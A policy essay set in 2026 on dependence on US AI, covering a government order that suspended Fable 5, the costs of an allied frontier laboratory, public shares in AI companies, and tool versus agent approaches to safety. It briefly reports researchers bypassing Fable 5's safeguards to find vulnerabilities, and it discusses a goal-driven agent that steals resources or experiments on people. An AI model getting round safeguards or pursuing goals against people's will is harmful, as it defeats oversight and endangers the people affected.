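On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations defending against cyberattacks. On 12 June it was ordered to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it turned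 off both models for everyone, including Americans.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that the government heard Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved its return on 26 June. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

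There is little evidence of harm to users abroad. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access. Carns is the only source for this, and the article names no hospital. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

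The episode still strengthened the case for an independent laboratory. It showed that Washington could cut off its allies in one evening, whereas before June an American "kill switch" had been a hypothetical worry. Britain lost access even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the terms for restoring access were between Anthropic and the US government. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called on the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

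### Pricing a laboratory at the frontier

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out what independence would take. He imagines a core coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the US for security. The laboratory would be organised like a private AI company, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

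| Item | What it covers | Cost ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Domestic political support | Cheaper electricity for industry, and payments to people and regions that lose out | 80 |
| Staff | About 3,150 people, and compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Rented compute | Chips to use while the data centres are under construction | 25 |
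| Acquisitions | Roughly half of the coalition's existing AI companies | 25 |
| Grid and power stations | New capacity | 10 |
| Energy | Running the data centres | 3 |
| Foreign AI agents | American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | | 486–511 |

These are one analyst's rough figures. Leicht says that he is no expert on chips and that his compute numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His staff items add up to $62.5 billion, not $65 billion. They include $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, who would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for energy also looks low. Data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, so his budget would last about a year at full power. These discrepancies don't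 change the total much, because compute is well over half of it.

The project would have far more chips than anything in the public sector. In two hours, three million chips could supply the 6 million GPU-hours that the main Apertus run used. Leicht wants so many because the laboratory would need them for experiments and for the thousands of coding agents that would help its researchers, as well as for the final training run.

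Governments have committed far less. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Even if all of it arrives, €30 billion (about $35 billion) is 7 per cent of Leicht's total, and the public part is just over 2 per cent. Tan and colleagues counted more than $18 billion in public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries in 2024–25. The EU's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 sets a target of €422 billion (about $490 billion) in total investment over ten years. That is close to Leicht's total, but it covers chips, clouds and software as well as AI, and the Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from.

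The coalition could afford the laboratory. It would cost $125 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the EU's output, and in 2025 Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund to spend over 12 years. But Leicht told Reed (2026) a week after the shutdown that probably no treasury would happily buy its share, since the project has no clear way to earn the money back. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, and concludes that the project won't happen.

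The laboratory would also depend on American chips, and a US government that wouldn't let foreigners use Fable 5 has little reason to let them buy the means to build their own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold things that American AI companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the laboratory. Brookings warns against using these supplies to apply pressure, because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht himself calls the bet highly risky. It would also use up the coalition's best leverage on securing the right to keep buying from an American company.

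### Is second place worthless?

A cheaper plan is to stay a few months behind the frontier, as Mistral and the Chinese developers have tried to do with varying success. Leicht thinks that this "fast-follower" strategy is no answer to the problem, and he considers two futures:

- The US keeps its best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, and those models bring decisive economic and military advantages. A second-best model is then little help. The follower would also fall further behind, because it could no longer study the leading models or train on their answers.
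- The US goes on selling its best models. Other countries can then buy them and spend the savings on putting them to good use.

So a follower fails in the first future, the only one that would justify a big public project, and is unnecessary in the second. Leicht therefore wants governments to fund the moonshot in full or not at all.

The argument works if those are the only two futures, but in June 2026 the US cut off its allies for less than three weeks and then relented, which fits neither. A hospital needs something to use during such a gap, and a model a few months behind would do for nearly everything. A follower would also help if the US kept selling but raised its prices or attached political conditions, because a buyer with a decent alternative can refuse. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful for work with confidential data. He would encourage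 private ones, but not a grand public project.

He expects his proposed laboratory to start as a follower too, with a first model some months behind the frontier, and thinks it might catch up about two years after launch. If the US cut off foreign access to its models during those two years, the laboratory would have the same problems as any follower, including the loss of the American coding agents its researchers would need at first. A cutoff would therefore be nearly as bad for the moonshot as for the cheaper plan, unless the coalition started before it happened.

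Much depends on how valuable a short lead is. Leicht told Reed that if a new material takes 24 months to reach production anyway, hearing about it a few months late may hardly matter. He fears that the lead will compound as AI speeds up research and manufacturing, but if it doesn't, being second is good enough.

Leicht is right about governments that promise full independence and then fund a laboratory that follows the frontier. They would be paying for protection against short interruptions and describing it as protection against a permanent one.

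### Cheaper ways to depend less

**Pooling existing efforts.** Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, but keep control of how they use the results. Brookings would focus the effort on robots and industrial systems for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The Airbus analogy fits these buyers better, because a national railway resembles a 1970s airline much more than a chatbot user does, and governments can commit it to buying. EU public authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so some of the money wouldn't need a new budget.

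The suggested starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1 per cent of Leicht's number, and expects its main models around 2028 and 2030. Pooling on this scale is feasible, but Brookings thinks the full programme would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. The full programme also wouldn't give a programmer in Lyon a replacement for Fable 5.

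**Specialising in open models.** Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that catching up is worth the cost if the best American model is only a few percentage points better. Smaller models also run in smaller data centres and use less electricity. Nobody can switch off an open model that a hospital has already downloaded, so this is by far the cheapest protection against another cut-off like the one in June 2026. Brookings also wants open-weight models as a fallback.

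The gap is sometimes larger than a few points, though. Mythos 5 was valuable because it could find software flaws that other models missed, and a country that defends its banks with last year's model may fail to stop an attacker who has this year's. Developers could also stop releasing free models.

Leicht's first choice is for allies to make themselves useful to the American AI industry and bargain for access in return. In a "compute-for-access" deal, a country with spare land and electricity might host data centres in exchange for a guaranteed right to use the models that run there. This costs little and gives people the best models instead of a local substitute.

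The guarantee would be hard to enforce. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June and still had to cut them off, so a contract with a company holds only as long as the US government allows it. An agreement with the government would be better, but Leicht doubts that anything truly binds the present administration. Washington may also object to the alternatives. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under the draft, according to Brookings, governments can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter, but that wording could cover a joint laboratory.

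A deal for access to American AI is only as reliable as a country's ability to retaliate if the access is cut off. The Netherlands makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and South Korea makes much of the world's memory for AI chips, so the US government has reasons to keep its promises to them. Most countries supply nothing that American AI companies would miss. They mostly have to trust that a guarantee of access will be kept, so they have the strongest reason to keep a good open model on their own computers.

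## Public shares in private AI companies

A government that can't justify spending $500 billion on a frontier laboratory could instead take shares in a company that already has one. An ordinary share gives its owner part of any profit the company pays out and a vote on who runs it. Lawyers can separate these rights, and the main proposals of 2026 differ in how much of each the public would get.

| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Votes | Where the income would go | Status |
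| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders bill: half of each large US AI company | A federal fund under a seven-member commission | Half of all votes | Payments to the public and social spending | Introduced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Not specified | Payments to citizens | Published in April 2026 as an early idea |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | The US government, to start such a fund | Not settled | The same fund | Under discussion |
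| 1–2 per cent of Sarvam, an Indian developer | India's central government | Not announced | Not announced | Company open to it in July 2026 |

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to a federal fund, which would then own half of it. The company would lose no cash, but someone who had owned 10% of it would now own 5%.

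Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz designed this kind of tax. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, about 1.6 times as many as Apertus's main training run. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. That is much faster than AT&T, which took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

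Founders often keep control through special shares with extra votes, so the bill makes each company give the fund shares in the same mix the company already has. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each. If the fund received 100 ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 100 of 290 votes. If it received 90 ordinary shares and 10 founders' shares, it would have half the votes, 190 of 380.

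A commission would cast these votes and choose as many directors as the shares allow. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with at most four from one party. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

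In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board. With half the seats, government directors could block any plan that needs a majority, but they would need a private director's support to pass their own. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. This might stop it from getting OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together, although an owner of half of each company would be unusually well placed to do so.

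The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Roll Call (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in November's midterm elections, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still treat a company that moves its headquarters abroad as American if, for example, its managers stay in the United States. This provision would not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

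### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper published on 6 April 2026 and described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to them. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where its first assets would come from. OpenAI's page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

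In July it emerged that OpenAI had made a more definite offer. After more than a year of talks with White House officials, it had proposed donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes. Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack* cited a Financial Times report that the purpose was to "clear political obstacles". The article called the plan absurd and predicted that it would fail because the other companies had no reason to join.

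Trump likes the general idea of public shares in AI companies. He told TIME that the US "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October). A Reuters source said Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July (cited in CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

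Acquiring a small stake is much more feasible than passing the Sanders bill, because the administration has already acquired stakes in companies without a vote in Congress. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

### India's stake in Sarvam

India's proposed stake is more like a payment for services. The government has allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, at the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised price. In return, the government would receive instruments that convert into shares when Sarvam completes a $300 million funding round, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The round values the company at $1.5 billion, so a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million.

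At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running all the chips for a year would cost about $72 million, and the mission's maximum subsidy of 40 per cent would be $29 million. India would therefore get back roughly what it spends on a year of computing, plus any later rise in the share price. That is one or two US cents for each of its 1.45 billion people. Taking shares makes sense as a condition for the subsidy, but not as a way to distribute the wealth from AI.

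Das reported on 30 July, in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*, that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar was open to the government owning stakes in companies that build frontier models. Others doubt that governments should own such companies at all. The software entrepreneur Harish Mehta told the Hindustan Times, in *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*, that governments are used to owning roads and power plants, but much of an AI company's value lies in researchers who can leave.

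### What the shares are worth

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Five per cent of that is

0.05 × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion,

or about $206 for each of 340 million US residents. They would get it only once, because the government would have to sell all the shares to pay them. If it kept the shares and each year paid out 5 per cent of their value, the rate in the Sanders bill, each resident would get about $10 a year.

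| Holding | Total value | Per resident, if sold | Per resident per year, at 5 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5 per cent at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| 5 per cent at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $206 | $10 |
| 50 per cent at $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 |
| 5 per cent of six large companies | $800 billion | $2,353 | $118 |
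| The Sanders fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 |

The six-company estimate comes from Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and share prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would receive about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is around $400 per resident per year, and the income would end after the tenth year.

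Valuations also overstate what a large seller would receive. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but investors had become more cautious by November. The company cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion and raised the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A government trying to sell $70 billion of shares in that market would probably have had to accept a lower price.

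The $7 trillion figure comes from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5 per cent a year would take $350 billion, and the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise it. To supply that much from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. This is nearly as much as the $725 billion that four of the biggest companies planned to invest in 2026. Fortune (2026) lists the source of the fund's income among the plan's unanswered questions and notes that AI companies need a lot of cash.

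Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence. But if it sold 5 per cent of its holding each year to help fund the public's dividend, its stake in each company would fall from 50 to 47.5 per cent in the first year, and it could no longer block a decision by itself. After ten years it would have about 30 per cent, though it might still be the largest shareholder in many companies.

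Using the votes could cost money too, because investors will pay less for a company whose directors may put worker welfare ahead of profit. If this reduced share prices by a fifth, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,030 to $820. The loss could be worthwhile if the votes prevented serious harm, but the senator's office doesn't include it in the estimate.

### Profit without votes, votes without profit

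The US government has already made deals that separate profit from control. It invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and took no seat on the board. It also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions.

A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI with ordinary votes would be much closer to the Intel deal than to the US Steel one. It would decide a vote only if the other shareholders were almost evenly split. A golden share, like the one in the US Steel deal, could pay the government nothing and still let it block a merger or a move abroad.

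Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign plan, would separate control from ownership entirely. The public would appoint or elect just over half of each frontier company's directors, however many shares it owned. Such a board could adopt plans as well as block them, which the Sanders commission couldn't do by itself. (The plan supports public ownership of half the shares as well.)

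The government already has a claim on profits through corporate tax. A US company owes $21 in federal tax on $100 of taxable profit. If it paid out the remaining $79, a 5 per cent shareholder would get $3.95. Raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent would bring in about the same amount, without requiring anyone to manage a fund. The advantage of shares over the tax is that their value can rise long before a company makes a profit.

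### Shareholder, customer and regulator

The US government buys AI services from the companies whose shares it might own, and it oversees them under a voluntary safety accord. On 3 December 2026 officials met the companies that had signed the accord and set deadlines for hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Owning a stake in AI companies would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, expect it to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless use of AI. For example, if the fund's holdings gained value when Nvidia sold more chips, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

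Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies without having made them greener. This is weak evidence about Senator Sanders's bill, because the Norwegian fund typically owns only a percent or two of a company, which is too little to direct it. But Sanders and Schneier also point out that Norway's dependence on oil money has held back its climate policy. This applies much better to a fund that pays every American $1,000 a year, because voters would notice if a new safety rule reduced the payment.

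A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI wouldn't create that kind of dependence, since $3.5 billion a year is about 0.05 per cent of federal spending. The greater danger is favouritism. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5, it would have profited from any customers who switched to OpenAI. Even if officials had acted purely for security reasons, nobody outside the government could have been sure.

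*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI is also a shareholder. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. Companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue.

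These limits would make it harder for officials to use the shares to censor a model or protect a favourite company, but they would also remove most of the public's say over what the company builds. The conflict of interest would remain, because Congress would still spend the fund's income and write the laws that affect it. The Sanders bill keeps the shares' votes, even though this allows more political control. It protects the commissioners from arbitrary dismissal, bans them from owning AI shares and makes them wait five years before working for an AI company.

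Sanders and Schneier would avoid the problem by taxing AI companies and paying for public models like Apertus. A tax on all AI companies still gives the government an interest in the industry's profits, but not in one company beating another.

### Can shareholders redirect a company?

B Cavello, director of emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, objects for a different reason. Cavello told Mother Jones that owning shares is "not where I would focus", because it means giving up on other kinds of regulation and leaving others to decide how AI develops. Money from OpenAI's profits doesn't give a town the computers, models or skills to build something that OpenAI won't. Cavello would rather distribute those more widely, for instance by reserving 20 per cent of each data centre's capacity for public uses.

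This is a strong objection to OpenAI's offer, since a few dollars a year would not enable anyone to build a model. It is weaker against the Sanders bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that votes and board seats would let the public block harmful decisions and push for better ones. If its board agreed, a company could reserve computing time for universities, release a model's weights or cancel a dangerous product. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also warn that a voluntary deal would probably give the government non-voting shares, or only part of the revenue.

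The history of OpenAI suggests that formal control isn't always enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Public directors who ordered researchers to abandon a project might get the same response, although fewer researchers could escape such orders by changing employers if the government had half the votes at every large American AI company.

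Governments can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government had no stake in Nvidia. The Sanders bill requires voting through a commission that publishes its votes, which would at least let people see what the government was asking for.

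Cavello's 20 per cent rule wouldn't need shares either, because Congress could impose it on data centres by law. Shareholder votes are more useful for decisions that are hard to write into law in advance, such as whether a model is ready for release. But the commissioners would still have to decide what the companies should build. The bill's goals of worker welfare and public safety might lead them to favour tools over general agents, while the yearly payment would give them a reason to favour whatever raised the share price.

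## Narrow systems and tools instead of general agents

A fund that owned half of OpenAI would still have to decide what OpenAI should build. One possible answer is to build only narrow systems and tools, not general agents. Good examples already exist and cost little compared with a frontier model, so this is probably the easiest alternative to start. Keeping to narrow tools may be harder, because people who have a useful tool often want it to do the rest of the job.

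### Two scales

A narrow system does one task or works in one domain, while a general one handles many tasks, including some its developers never trained it for. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who chooses the goals and takes the actions. These two scales are easy to confuse, but they are separate. For example, a self-driving car is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool.

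| System | Narrow or general | Tool or agent | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Very narrow | Tool | Choose the protein and decide what to do with the prediction |
| A translation model | One task, but on almost any subject | Tool | Supply the text and use the result |
| A chatbot that only answers | General | Tool | Ask, judge the answer and act on it |
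| A coding agent | Fairly general, since software can do so many things | Agent | Set the goal and perhaps review the work |

Keeping a system narrow is a more durable limit than keeping a general model from acting on its own. To turn a chatbot into an agent, a developer lets the model run commands, feeds the results back to it and repeats, without changing any of its parameters. Nobody can turn AlphaFold into an office assistant that way, because it never learned anything about offices.

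A narrow system can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed the scoring in their molecule-designing model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the model produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents.

### Display or execute

The tool–agent distinction became prominent in AI safety through Holden Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhumanly intelligent agent goals that were safe for humanity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the safety argument, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought it would be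 safer not to build an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In his scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a system that does only the first.

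The developer keeps a tool from becoming an agent by not writing the part that acts. If a tool needed more data, it would display a request, and people could gradually let it collect some kinds by itself. A developer might still want an agent in order to beat everyone else. Karnofsky replied that such a person would ignore the institute's safety theories too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop unsafe launches, though he didn't design any.

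A tool that displays plans is also only as safe as the reader's ability to tell a good plan from a bad one. *Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the AI is itself an unusually capable resource, so the best plan may be to let it act. The distinction between displaying and acting is even less clear with software, because the code a tool displays becomes an action as soon as someone runs it.

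### Services instead of one mind

Another proposal keeps the superhuman abilities but spreads them over many systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, called it Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how one service might translate, another design circuits and another criticise the designs, while others develop new services. Together they could do anything that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is supposed to do. Drexler told EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" without implying that the result is an agent.

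He illustrates the difference with medical research. An agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or experiment on people against their will, unless someone had thought to rule this out. But medical research consists of hundreds of jobs. One system could model cells, another propose experiments, and a third look for flaws in the proposals. People would still decide where the money goes, which experiments use living subjects and which treatments reach patients, as the law often already requires.

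Drexler accepts agents with bounded tasks. An agent can drive a car to an address, for example, because that task ends when the car arrives. He would discourage broad, open-ended goals through guidelines instead of bans. He thought guidelines might be enough because services looked easier to build than a general agent and just as valuable.

Large language models have undermined part of that case. One general model now translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code. Companies sell these abilities as separate services, as Drexler expected, but the same model also makes a general agent fairly easy to build. He had acknowledged that comprehensive services could be used to build such agents unless someone imposed constraints. Guidelines look less adequate now that building one takes little extra work.

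### Three properties and five tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would rather have governments impose the constraints. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) adds intelligence as a third scale alongside autonomy and generality. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre considers systems that are strong in all three the most dangerous. Tool AI is roughly any other system that people can control.

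He proposes five tiers of regulation. The examples here apply his definitions to current kinds of system.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three, such as a spam filter | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as an expert-level chatbot that can't act | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
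| 3 | Strong in all three, such as an expert-level general agent | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any model above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running the system at 10²⁰ operations per second. Grok 4's training used about half the operations the training cap would allow. He would enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips, so the plan depends on who controls computing power.

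Tier 3 would work like a ban for now, though it isn't formally one. The developer would have to give a numerical probability of serious harm and justify it, as engineers do for aircraft. One way to do this is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can do this for short programs and simple properties, but nobody can do it for a large language model.

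New agencies take years to set up, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers and operators of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be strictly liable, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Any company involved could be required to pay all the damages and then recover shares from the others. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or small, or that people can reliably control it.

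A chatbot's tier depends largely on how regulators interpret "passive". Under Aguirre's definition, a system has strong autonomy if someone can easily make it carry out complex tasks without much supervision, even if it was sold as a chatbot. He listed GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. By 2026 companies were selling the same models both as chatbots and as agents, so a strict regulator might put most leading chatbots in tier 3, while a lenient one would let a company sell a "passive" model that its customers could turn into an agent in an afternoon. The scheme is much easier to administer for narrow systems.

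### What narrow systems have achieved

The best argument for staying with narrow systems is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, takes a protein's amino-acid sequence as input. It also uses similar sequences from other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It outputs a three-dimensional position for every atom except hydrogen, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of the chain.

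DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a contest on protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and a European public research institute later put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free.

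Drug designers still have to check AlphaFold's predictions with experiments. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) reports substantial errors in about a tenth of the parts with the highest confidence scores. But AlphaFold can't act on its mistakes, so in most cases checking is all that safety requires.

Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. That is well within reach of a university, and academics have caught up. DeepMind initially released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, without its code. About six months later, a group at MIT published Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy that anyone may use commercially.

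Not every field can expect a system like AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over half a century and placed in a public database, and a protein-prediction contest provided an agreed measure of success. Few other fields have such a database or such a measure. A government that wants more systems like AlphaFold could pay for the databases and contests, and let several teams compete to build the models.

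Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, had to create its own data. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. According to Hao (2022), in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, they recorded more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The first model trained on it was 86 per cent accurate. Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku used, later reported 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. At 92 per cent, about one word in twelve is wrong. That is accurate enough to make an archive of old broadcasts searchable, but not to produce a court transcript.

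People gave recordings of their voices to an organisation they knew, and Te Hiku shares the data only for uses that benefit Māori. That control is the main advantage of its system over a commercial product. OpenAI's Whisper, a general speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, also covers Māori. If Whisper's successors become more accurate, Te Hiku will still have a reason to run its own system, but users who only want a transcript may have no reason to choose it.

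### General models in the laboratory

The same thing is happening to specialised scientific systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took three days. A year later an advanced version of Gemini, its general model, read the problems in ordinary language and reached gold-medal standard within the contest's four and a half hours.

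By October 2026, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical research manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can't tell how far the model has been specialised for mathematics until they can use it.

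The evidence outside mathematics is more disputed. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited its general model with a part in a biological discovery. A Copenhagen group then told The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In a cleaner test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

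General models weaken the hope that science will need specialised systems for most of its work. A laboratory that can ask one general model to read papers, write code and run AlphaFold has little reason to buy three separate tools. AlphaFold itself is not obsolete, since a general model can call it much as a biologist would.

Aguirre admits that giving up AGI could mean waiting longer for some cures, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, but can't undo a disaster. The argument is persuasive if the risk of disaster is substantial and the wait is not too long, though it will be less persuasive to someone whose disease AGI might have cured sooner.
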